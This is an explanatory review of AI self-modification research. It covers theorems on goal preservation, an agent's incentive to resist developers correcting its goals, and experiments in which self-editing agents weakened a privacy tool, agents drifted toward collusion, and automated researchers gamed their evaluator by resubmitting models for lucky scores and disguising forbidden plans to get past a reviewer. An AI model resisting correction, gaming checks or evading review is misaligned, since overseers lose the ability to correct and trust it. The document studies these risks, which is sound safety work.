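| Ignorant | Its present self | The present goal | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its changed self | The present goal | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it scores the future by whatever goal it will have then. Everitt and colleagues prove that replacing its goal with one that always gives the top score is always an optimal choice for this agent. In the worst case, its only remaining aim is to survive so that it keeps receiving that score.

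The ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now. The second theorem shows that modifying itself doesn't change the value it calculates, so it may modify itself by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits.

Only the realistic agent predicts that its changed self will play badly and counts this as a loss. Everitt and colleagues' third theorem shows that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original goal in the situations it reaches. At each step, if the next policy would act worse after some possible observation, choosing it would lower expected utility, so an agent that is choosing optimally won't choose it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. Hibbard had shown that an optimal policy without self-modification exists, while Everitt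 and colleagues show that no optimal policy makes a harmful change, even if it breaks ties at random.

This protection becomes a problem when the original goal is wrong. A realistic agent resists developers who try to correct its utility function. If they designed it to learn its values gradually, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that stops learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess player keeping its goal but hacking the chess program to report wins.

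### Trusting a smarter successor

The realistic agent has to know what its changed self will do, which is difficult if the change makes it smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict everything its successor would do would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent building a smarter successor has to reason about it in general terms.

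The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes why formal proof doesn't easily solve this. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It would like to reason that the successor will act only on what it has proved, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe. For this it needs to prove, for every statement P about safety, that

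if the axioms prove P, then P is true

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents an agent from proving that it can trust every proof made by a successor that reasons in the same system. A consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. The agent can therefore vouch for its successor's action only if it has already proved that particular action safe, which requires predicting the action in detail, and it can't do that.

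An agent can prove that a system with weaker axioms than its own is sound, but then each generation can trust only a weaker successor. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, describes an attempted solution called Marcello's Waterfall. It fails because the agent keeps trusting its future self to achieve the goal, and so puts the work off forever. Other constructions avoid both problems, but only in simplified formal models.

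The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's proof that its rewrites are optimal assumes that its axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. Small rewrites are easier to justify, since the machine could prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worthwhile without proving anything about the rest of its reasoning.

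These results don't show that safe self-modification is impossible. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but treats proof as the best available model of reasoning about a smarter successor. Some of the same obstacles appear in early attempts to replace certainty with probabilities.

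Proof may still become more practical. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and language models makes it worth requiring self-modifying programs to attach a proof to every change. But a proof needs a precise statement of what must stay the same, and nobody has one for honesty in a language model. Even AlphaEdit's proof covers only a chosen sample of facts.

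### When the agent misjudges the edit

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification does, and they call removing this assumption an important next step. The editing experiments show how much this assumption matters. For example, a developer can want a model to stay accurate without knowing that training it to sound warmer will make it less accurate.

A self-editing model would have the same problem. The realistic agent compares the value of staying as it is with the value of its predicted future self. If the prediction is wrong, the agent can choose an edit that destroys the goal it used to make the comparison.

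Even an agent that knows the risk may accept it. Suppose an edit would raise the chess player's win rate from 80% to 85%, but with probability p it also damages the goal, and the win rate falls to 20%. The expected win rate after the edit is

0.85 − 0.65p

This is above 80% if p is less than about 7.7%. A realistic agent that knows p is 5% therefore makes the edit, and has a one in 20 chance of losing its goal. An agent that wrongly believes p is zero makes the edit no matter how large p is.

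The theorems also require a utility function that the agent can consult, and a language model's dispositions don't take this form. The dispositions share parts of the network, depend on context and don't reliably match what the model reports about itself. Omohundro recognised that early systems might have goals buried in complicated algorithms, and expected them to make those goals explicit. But making a disposition explicit and then acting on the explicit version is also an edit, and it may have side effects.

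### What happens over fifty edits

Small risks add up when a system modifies itself repeatedly. Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of damaging a given disposition, such as honesty, and that these chances are independent. The probability that the disposition is still intact after 50 edits is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

so there is almost a 40% chance that at least one edit has damaged it. To keep the disposition intact with 99% probability, the risk per edit would have to be about 1 in 5,000. Confirming a risk that low by experiment would take roughly 15,000 independent trial edits without a single failure, for the usual 95% confidence.

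The 1% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this risk for a model's values. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, and the table shows how much it matters.

| Assumption about the 50 edits | Probability that the disposition is intact |
|---|---|
| 1% risk each, all failures due to one shared cause | 99% |
| 1% risk each, independent | 60.5% |
| 1% risk each, failures never occur together | 50% |
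| Risk starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each edit | 17% |

Assuming that the edits fail independently overstates the risk if they tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if a system uses the same method every time, either the method harms honesty or it doesn't, and 50 uses may be little riskier than one. A later edit can also repair earlier damage. With some newer methods for editing facts, early edits made later ones work better.

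It is too optimistic if each edit makes the next one riskier, as happened with the older methods for editing facts. A system that judges its own edits may also accept riskier ones after an edit that weakens its caution.

### Why a changed goal may not look like a mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that an AI would use its present preferences to choose its future ones. This is their reply to people who expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to notice that its goals differ from what its developers intended and to correct them. Evolution shaped humans to spread their genes, but people who learn this go on caring about the things they already love instead of deciding to have as many children as possible.

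They also expect small differences early on to lead to very different results. An AI might have an impulse like curiosity without valuing it for its own sake. Once it could calculate which information was worth having, it might remove the impulse as unnecessary. They think kindness could disappear in a similar way.

Their most important point for self-editing is that an AI has a reason to correct mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate predictions, so an AI benefits from fixing a fault that makes its predictions wrong. But an AI that wants to bake 300-metre-tall cheesecakes finds that wanting this leads to more of them, so by its own standard nothing is wrong. If an edit accidentally changes a goal, the agent may therefore protect the new goal as carefully as it protected the old one.

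This is an argument from analogy. The editing experiments support the claim that changes to a model can have unintended effects, but they don't show that kindness is especially likely to be lost. When Anthropic trained models on its principles, good behaviour spread to situations quite unlike the training examples. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people sometimes revise their values after reading a story or hearing an argument, so not every mind simply defends the goals it has.

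### Refraining, testing and rolling back

A careful agent might respond to these risks by not modifying itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that whether AI systems do this depends on the order in which they gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk that an improved system won't share their goals, and solving that problem. Lawfare, which published the paper, summarises it as arguing that whatever makes AI hard for humans to align should also make AI systems hesitate to improve themselves. The danger is that a system could improve itself before it can recognise the risk, but Salib thinks safer orders are much more likely.

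This reply has two problems. First, some agents already rewrite their own instructions and memory, although even their developers can't reliably predict the side effects of a change. Second, a system that learned to preserve its goals in a successor would protect people only if those goals were good.

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano doubts that stable self-improvement needs special attention, because a system that reasons as well as a human should handle it correctly. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a reply to Christiano, suggests that a system with human-level ability in mathematical philosophy make only tens of significant improvements to itself, after which the smarter system that resulted would devise a reliable way to make more. If each improvement carried a 1% risk of losing a disposition, the disposition would have about an 82% chance of surviving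 20 improvements. Researchers have begun to test whether current models are cautious about modifying themselves by letting them train themselves repeatedly and asking them which changes they would accept.

Testing each edit before adopting it would also help. If a test caught 90% of damaging edits and the system rejected them, the risk per edit would fall from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of making 50 edits without damage would rise to about 95%. But a test tends to miss the same kind of damage every time. For example, many edits could pass a test made of plain questions and still leave misalignment that appears only with a particular cue.

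The last option is to undo bad edits. Schmidhuber's earlier self-modifying programs did this with the success-story algorithm, which periodically reversed changes that hadn't led to faster reward. It used a record of the rewards instead of a proof. A language model can restore saved weights exactly, but there is no running score for honesty as there is for reward. Restoring the weights also doesn't reverse what the model did in the meantime.

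Someone also has to decide whether an edit was bad, and if the edited system decides, it uses the values that the edit may have damaged. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on trusting successors, favours work that assumes a fixed level of the learning algorithm that self-modification doesn't reach. Such a level could hold the original goals and the power to restore them. Omohundro doubted that barriers of this kind would hold, because a capable agent would treat them as problems to solve, for instance by building another agent to make the forbidden change. An agent does have a reason to want such a check before a bad edit, since the check protects its current goals, but it may have a reason to remove the check once the edit has been made.

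## What has happened when AI systems changed themselves or other models?

Current AI systems can't reliably predict what an edit would do to their goals, but many already rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools, and some train other models. In the experiments so far, the results have depended heavily on how the system found out whether a change had worked.

### Rewriting their own instructions

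In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Oleg Stroganov gave six models an empty system prompt and the tools to rewrite it. In each round, a model drafted a new prompt and tested it by talking to a copy of itself running on the draft. It then adopted the draft, threw it away or declared that it had finished. Almost all runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

Stroganov used three instructions. One set no goal and told the model that it could do nothing if it preferred. The other two asked it to make itself happier or better, and let it decide what those words meant. Each model did three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54. The table shows how many of the three runs ended because the model chose to stop, and how many of its own drafts it rejected.

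| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.6% |

The Claude models usually stopped within three rounds, while the others often kept making changes that achieved very little. In one late round, Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and described the result as a "genuine step forward".

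To check whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov generated answers to test questions the models had written, using both the old prompt and the new one. The same model then compared the answers without knowing which prompt had produced each. Claude Opus preferred the new version in 7 of 10 comparisons and the old one in 1. GPT-5.1 preferred the old version in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new one in 3, and couldn't reliably choose in the other 7, so it judged its changes harmful more often than helpful. GPT-4o, as described earlier, couldn't tell the versions apart. The first prompt a model wrote for itself beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

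The models also tested poorly. They used only one conversation per test, and in the 631 notes and explanations they wrote while trying to improve themselves, they never considered that one version might have looked better by chance. A careful agent is supposed to compare the value of changing with the value of staying the same, but these models made that comparison with almost no data.

### Which values stayed in the prompts?

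Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt onward. A search of the 134 prompts that models wrote without an assigned goal found no language about manipulation, domination or seeking power.

Other wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped the words it had used for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. Claude Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The instruction to become happier also had a side effect. Only 31% of the resulting prompts mentioned the user, compared with 99% when models tried to become better.

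These results cover only the text of the prompts, and Stroganov didn't test whether the models' behavior changed too. Claude Sonnet may be just as helpful with an eight-word prompt as with a 269-word one, because its weights stayed the same. The weights may also explain why some values lasted. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, each model's answers resembled its own finished prompts more closely than the other models' prompts.

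A model's stated attitude to being changed is also a weak guide to what it will do. In one run, GPT-5.1 kept rewriting itself until it reached the 20-round limit, even though its final prompt included the words "You are not here to optimize yourself". Every model adopted at least one new prompt in every run, even when it was allowed to do nothing.

Training can change such statements too. The model described earlier, which learned to regard advanced AIs as moral persons, once endorsed copying its weights to avoid deletion, but its behavior in workplace scenarios hardly changed.

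### When agents revise their own values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* describes experiments in which agents running on Claude Opus 5 spent 15 sessions improving a program. The agents read a short statement of values at the start of each session. One statement favoured openness to change, and another favoured conservation, meaning caution and proven methods. Across six tasks, the openness agents scored higher than agents given no values, and the conservation agents scored lower. The openness agents also wrote longer and more complex programs. In these runs, the researchers restored the original statement before every session.

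They then let agents edit the statement while working on a programming contest problem. The openness agents' average score fell from 571,927 to 557,242, and the conservation agents' score rose from 511,544 to 536,851. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank by about two thirds.

The agents' scores moved to the middle, but this doesn't show that their values became more moderate. According to a preliminary analysis, most of the value statements became highly specific to the task, and the statements tended to grow to several times their original length. The agents could see their scores on practice tests, so they may have started using the statement to give advice on scoring better.

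If so, the task changed the values, whereas Omohundro expected agents to protect their values from change. This is only weak evidence against Omohundro, because a preference for bold changes is closer to a working style than to a final goal, and an agent that cares about its score has good reason to revise a working style that doesn't help. The researchers tested self-revision on only one task and didn't check how the revised statements would affect the agents' other work.

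### Learning from feedback on ordinary tasks

An agent can also change through the lessons it saves from its work. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) built a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first did five ordinary tasks. After each attempt, it found out whether it had completed the task and could save lessons in its standing instructions, memory procedures or reusable tools, depending on the run. It never received feedback on safety.

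The researchers then switched off self-editing and gave the assistant five new tasks, all of which it could complete safely. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to a copy that had never edited itself. They did this with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

The self-edited agents completed 47.2% of the new tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unedited copies. But they behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the unedited copies never did.

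That contrast is greatly exaggerated, because an automated process kept rewriting the tasks to find versions on which the self-edited agent failed and the unedited one didn't. Across all 3,435 attempts made during the search, the self-edited agents behaved unsafely 32% of the time and the unedited ones 24%. Only the self-edited agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the unedited one failed in 242. These figures show that self-editing made failures more common on these tasks. But the tasks were designed to cause failures, so the figures don't show how often self-editing would cause harm in ordinary use.

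Many of the failures began as sensible lessons. An agent might find it useful to combine a user's medical and travel records for one task, save this as a rule for all tasks, and later give private information to someone who shouldn't have it. One agent took a tool that removed private details by default and rewrote it to remove them only on request.

Changes to tools led to unsafe behaviour in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. A faulty tool can also cause harm even when the agent's reasoning looks harmless, because the fault is in the tool's code. This is the same kind of spillover as in weight editing, where a change that suits one situation also takes effect in others.

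### When past rewards change behaviour

Agents can also drift without deciding to save anything. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) added only each agent's past decisions and rewards to its prompt, without changing the weights or instructions.

In one experiment, agents solving mathematics problems could either reason directly or use a coding tool, which cost more. The tool was rarely worth the extra cost on easy problems but often helped with hard ones. The researchers trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to use the tool appropriately, one with preference pairs and the other with reinforcement learning. They then gave the agents up to five rounds of experience with easy problems and tested them on hard ones.

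| Model | Tool use, before | Tool use, after five rounds | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained with preference pairs | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The agents learned from success on easy problems to avoid the tool even when they needed it. Both trained models started out more accurate than the original and ended up less accurate. But the loss of tool use doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, since the model trained with reinforcement learning nearly halved its tool use between the first and fourth rounds and had the same accuracy in both.

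In a second experiment, eight copies of a larger Qwen model repeatedly chose whether to collude. Colluders gained if enough copies colluded and lost otherwise, and all the copies could see the results. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion increased over the three rounds, even among models trained to avoid it. When it took six or eight, collusion fell, often to almost nothing.

So experience pushed the agents towards whatever was rewarded, which could make their behavior better or worse. It's also unclear whether the agents classed collusion as wrong. In the one example Han and colleagues describe in detail, the agents reason about whether to share information or withhold it.

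Training held up better in a bargaining game. Some agents were assigned to raise a value and others to lower it, and an agent broke its role if it proposed a change in the wrong direction. The original Qwen model broke its role more often as the six rounds went on, while a version trained to keep to its role rarely did. So training doesn't always wear off with experience. Because the weights didn't change in any of these experiments, deleting the record of past rewards should restore the original behaviour.

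### Training on a predecessor's outputs

Changes to weights could be more serious, especially if each model trains the next and a small bias grows every time. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of growth. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck. Each model then produced the training data for its successor. A trait counted as amplified if, in any cycle from the fourth onward, it scored at least 15 points higher on a 100-point scale than in the first model with the trait.

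In most of the experiments, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model in every cycle, so only the data carried over. The traits usually stayed the same or faded. They grew in only 12 of 270 trials that used documents as data. Growth was also rare with conversations, and it depended on small details. The belief in luck grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but almost disappeared by the sixth cycle when there were 26. Larger amounts of data kept traits steady, in one case for 20 cycles, but didn't make them grow.

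Traits that did grow in these experiments usually made the model less coherent. The model with the strongest belief in luck mostly replied with strings of emojis. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural limit on growth, since people would notice such a model. But traits such as deception could do harm long before they became extreme.

With preference training, however, the belief in luck kept growing in many runs, in some to an extreme. The answers generally stayed coherent, although the sentences became much shorter in at least one case. Each new model started from the previous model's weights and was trained to prefer that model's answers to the original model's. This setup represents a company that keeps updating a model for users who always prefer the newest version. When the researchers started each cycle from the original weights instead, most of the growth disappeared.

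A likely reason is that each cycle rewarded the model for differing from the original, and the differences added up only if the next cycle began where the last one ended. The effects of editing facts seem to add up in a similar way. Liu and colleagues' method stayed stable over 10,000 edits partly because it calculated every edit from the original weights.

This is some of the best evidence against the idea that small errors must grow when AI systems train their successors. But it covers only models with at most 32 billion parameters, and those models didn't select the data, judge the results or try to strengthen the trait. A system that selected the outputs it preferred would be doing something closer to preference training, where traits did grow.

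### Training other models to behave better

AI systems have had more success at changing other models on purpose. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

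Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a plan, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks the evaluator would use but never saw the questions. They couldn't train the model on answers from a stronger model, so most methods used the small model's own outputs.

For each benchmark, the evaluator measured how much of the possible improvement the agent had achieved:

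share achieved = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

It then combined the shares from the n benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the nth root. For two benchmarks, shares of 0.64 and 0.25 give 0.4, while 0.9 and 0 give 0. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the failures in almost all comparisons on Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios and holds conversations with the model under test. This result is especially useful because Petri wasn't used to choose the methods.

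The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

### What the agents' training broke

The best method against deception shows how hard side effects are to avoid. The small model often knew a fact but contradicted it under pressure or after reading a false statement. The agent noted in its plan that training the model to ignore such text might also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions. So the agent created pairs of examples that differed only in whether the added statement was true, and included examples of following harmless formatting requests.

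Even so, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including deception. Mathematics scores also fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking. The evaluator was supposed to reject methods that damaged general abilities, but its tests were small, and a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points before it counted as clear damage.

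The choice of benchmarks mattered even more. The researchers scored one team on a single test of prompt injection, in which text that a model is processing contains hidden instructions. The team achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test, but its method achieved only 2.0% and −11.9% on two related tests, so it made the model worse on the second. Three teams that each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark all improved on their own benchmark, but their average change on the others was close to zero.

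A model can look safer just by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week reducing ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best acceptable version scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because it was too reluctant to answer harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Clear trade-offs between one kind of unsafe behaviour and another were rare in both this model and a 72-billion-parameter one, so the main side effect was reduced helpfulness.

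### Attempts to cheat

The researchers' monitor, which also ran on Claude models, found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted essentially the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In ten, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. Some attempts fell into more than one group.

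None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as the best, and only one case, a lucky resubmission, reached a top three. But this count covers only the cheating that the monitor detected. Some of these agents understood that chance could produce a better result and exploited it, a possibility that the models that rewrote their own prompts never considered.

### A model that trained a more capable one

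In the experiment closest to an AI system shaping its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some training in good behaviour, but not most of the training Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method.

It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

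The real gap may be larger than 7 points. Sonnet 5 used the same audit to compare its attempts, so the winning score may partly reflect luck or a good fit to that audit. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model normally goes through before release.

### How free were the systems to choose their own goals?

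None of these systems could freely edit its own goals. The table compares what each could change, who decided what the change was for, and who judged the result.

| Experiment | What the system could change | Who set the aim | Who judged the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models rewriting their prompts | Its own system prompt | The model, within a broad instruction | The same model |
| Coding agents revising their values | Its value statement and a program | The researchers | The agent, using practice scores |
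| Personal assistants | Its instructions, memory or tools | The simulated user | Another model, for task completion only |
| Agents learning from past rewards | Nothing directly, but its record of results grew | The researchers | The researchers' reward rules |
| Models training their successors | The next model's weights, through its outputs | The researchers | Nobody, as every cycle went ahead |
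| Automated alignment researchers | Another model's weights | The researchers | A separate evaluator with some hidden tests |

The models with the most choice over their aims could change only a prompt, not their weights. The agents that made the deepest deliberate changes were modifying other models to meet targets that people had chosen. Nobody has yet let a system choose its own goals and then train them into its own weights.

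The experiments also used different models, tasks and measures, so they can't show exactly how much an outside judge helps. But the improvements that carried over to new tests came from agents that had to satisfy several outside tests at once. The personal assistants received outside feedback only on whether they had finished the task, and their safety got worse. A system that chose its own goals would probably choose its own tests too. If it chose only one, it might see a large improvement, as the prompt injection team did, and not notice that the model had become worse at something very similar.

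## What should be checked before a change of values is accepted?

A developer who changes a model's values needs outside tests, as the automated researchers did, and has to prepare some of them before training begins. Suppose a company wants its model to be more candid with users. Researchers have developed most of the checks the company would need, but in separate experiments, none of which applied all of them to one change.

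### Writing down what should change

"More candid" can mean several things, so the company starts by writing down what it wants:

- The model should say so, without being asked, when its code fails or when it doesn't know an answer. It should point out a serious flaw in a user's plan and not back down just because the user objects.
- It should stay as accurate and tactful as before, refuse the same harmful requests and protect other people's private information.
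- The company has to decide some hard cases. Should the model criticise a poem that the user only asked it to proofread? Should it reveal confidential instructions from the business that deploys it?

The company should decide the hard cases before it sees the results, because otherwise it can describe almost any side effect as intended. It should also decide in advance how large a loss, for example in accuracy, would justify rejecting the change.

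### Recording the old model's behaviour

The company then records the old model's answers more than once, because a model answers differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had every model answer every question twice. Nothing had changed between the two sets of answers, so any difference was noise. On questions about self-interest, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points. If candour rose by 3 points on a similar test, the company would have little reason to think the training had worked.

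Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that each test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions, each worded in six ways, this was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a 2-point change instead of an 8-point one would take 480 questions instead of 30. Rewording the same questions helps much less, because a model tends to answer all the versions alike. Anyone who reports that a test found no change should therefore also report how large a change it could have missed.

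Averages can hide changes that cancel out. If the new model reports 50 failures that the old one concealed, but conceals 50 that the old one reported, its average score for candour is the same. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that counts new successes and new failures separately. The company can run this audit only if it has kept the individual answers.

### Training a matched control

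Fine-tuning can change a model regardless of what the examples teach. To measure this effect, the company trains another copy of the old model on the same conversations, but with answers that are no more candid than before. The EMERGE benchmark used matched controls of this kind.

Kaplan's results show how much a control can matter. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 79% after fine-tuning on good medical advice (the control) and 62% after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice. Without the control, the harmful advice would seem to have caused the whole 25-point fall, but about a third of that fall also appeared with good advice. The control's 8-point fall could be noise, since there were only 35 requests. Training each version more than once, from different random starting points, shows how much the results vary between runs.

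### Testing the new model

The company can now compare the old model, the control and the new one. To look for missed consequences, it applies the earlier tests of belief depth to candour. To look for spillover, it tests accuracy, refusals, tact and privacy, and reports each separately because an overall score can hide changes. In an early run of Kaplan's tests, the overall score across seven dispositions didn't change even though two of them had clearly shifted.

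Some tests should also resemble the training data, because conditional misalignment appears only when the right cue is in the prompt. If most of the candour examples were about code, the company should ask the model about other subjects in the format of a coding task.

The model's settings also matter. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures of good and harmful medical advice, then asked whether it would take more resources or power than its task needed. The table compares the model trained on 75% harmful advice with the control, which was trained only on good advice.

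| Measure | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Change in aligned answers about self-interest | −1 point | −30 points |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions | 2% | 42% |

The weights were the same in both columns, so a few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it doesn't seem to have been planning harm and then writing a harmless answer. Still, a company that tested candour only with reasoning on could approve a model that becomes evasive when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

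### Finding side effects nobody thought of

These tests all depend on someone thinking of the right question. The method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* starts from the models' answers instead:

1. The researchers sort a large collection of prompts into groups by subject or theme.
2. The old and new models answer the same prompts in free text. The researchers set aside some prompts from each group, with their answers, for step 4.
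3. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. In the candour example, it might be that the new model comments on users' motives.
4. Another language model reads the hypothesis and one of the answers set aside, without knowing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other.
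5. A statistical test checks whether these scores separate the two models.
6. A language model summarises the hypotheses that pass.

Testing many hypotheses produces false findings. If the two models were identical and each of 135 hypotheses had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass by luck. The researchers therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if the models don't differ in that way. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which

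p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m

They then accept the first k hypotheses. To accept 41 of 135, for example, the 41st-smallest p-value must be at most 0.015. On average, the procedure keeps false findings to about 5% of those accepted.

To check the method, the researchers planted 36 personas in a Gemini model, one at a time, by adding an instruction to its prompt. They searched for each persona four times and recovered it every time. A search counted as a recovery if any of 35 groups of prompts on other themes produced a correct hypothesis, but on average 65% of the groups did.

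They then compared three real models with the versions they came from. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Persona statements (135 groups) | Prompts that may elicit stereotypes (50 groups) | Common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits to facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
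| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ROME edits caused the drift towards Albanian and Soviet politics described earlier. The edited model also tended to turn its answers into assessments, with diagnostic labels and rating scales, possibly because the edits used structured questions. For the hypotheses that passed, the blinded model scored a random pair of answers in the right order 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

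Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge, in this case of the Harry Potter books. It had no detectable effect on responses to the persona prompts. But when asked to complete sentences about people and other subjects, the model more often left blanks or gave people the wrong roles. This effect was mild, with the right order in about 59% of pairs.

The unlearning result also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it finds only what its prompts bring out. With the persona prompts alone, the unlearned model would have seemed unchanged. The method is based on typical answers to single questions, so it can miss failures that are rare, that take deliberate effort to provoke or that develop over a conversation. The planted personas were probably easier to find than most side effects, because an instruction in the prompt can affect every answer. A hypothesis that passes helps tell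 the models apart, but parts of it may still be false.

At about 9 cents per hypothesis, covering all 200 groups would cost about $18. For that price, the company could also compare the new model with the matched control and set aside any differences that come from fine-tuning in general.

### Comparing the models' internals

Model diffing compares what happens inside two versions of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, describes it as a search for differences in their features or circuits. This comparison could reveal a change that none of the company's prompts bring out.

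*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple version. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words, and also added it back to the fine-tuned model to exaggerate what that model had learned. For a model trained on false baking advice, the results were full of words about cooking, although the texts were unrelated to cooking.

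An AI agent with these results identified the general aim of the training for 91% of 33 models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The first agent gave a largely correct, detailed description for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

The method failed when the researchers mixed the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, and the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Companies usually train values with varied data, so in the candour example a clean result could just mean that the training was too broad to leave a readable trace.

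In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the scores that the two models give to every possible next token, and find which tokens' scores rise most often. This method found more relevant words at every mixture of training data and unrelated text they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training data. They also tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to hold and hide 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, such as that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. The words that gained most, including "chocolate", pointed to at least a third of the beliefs, which leaves up to two thirds undetected.

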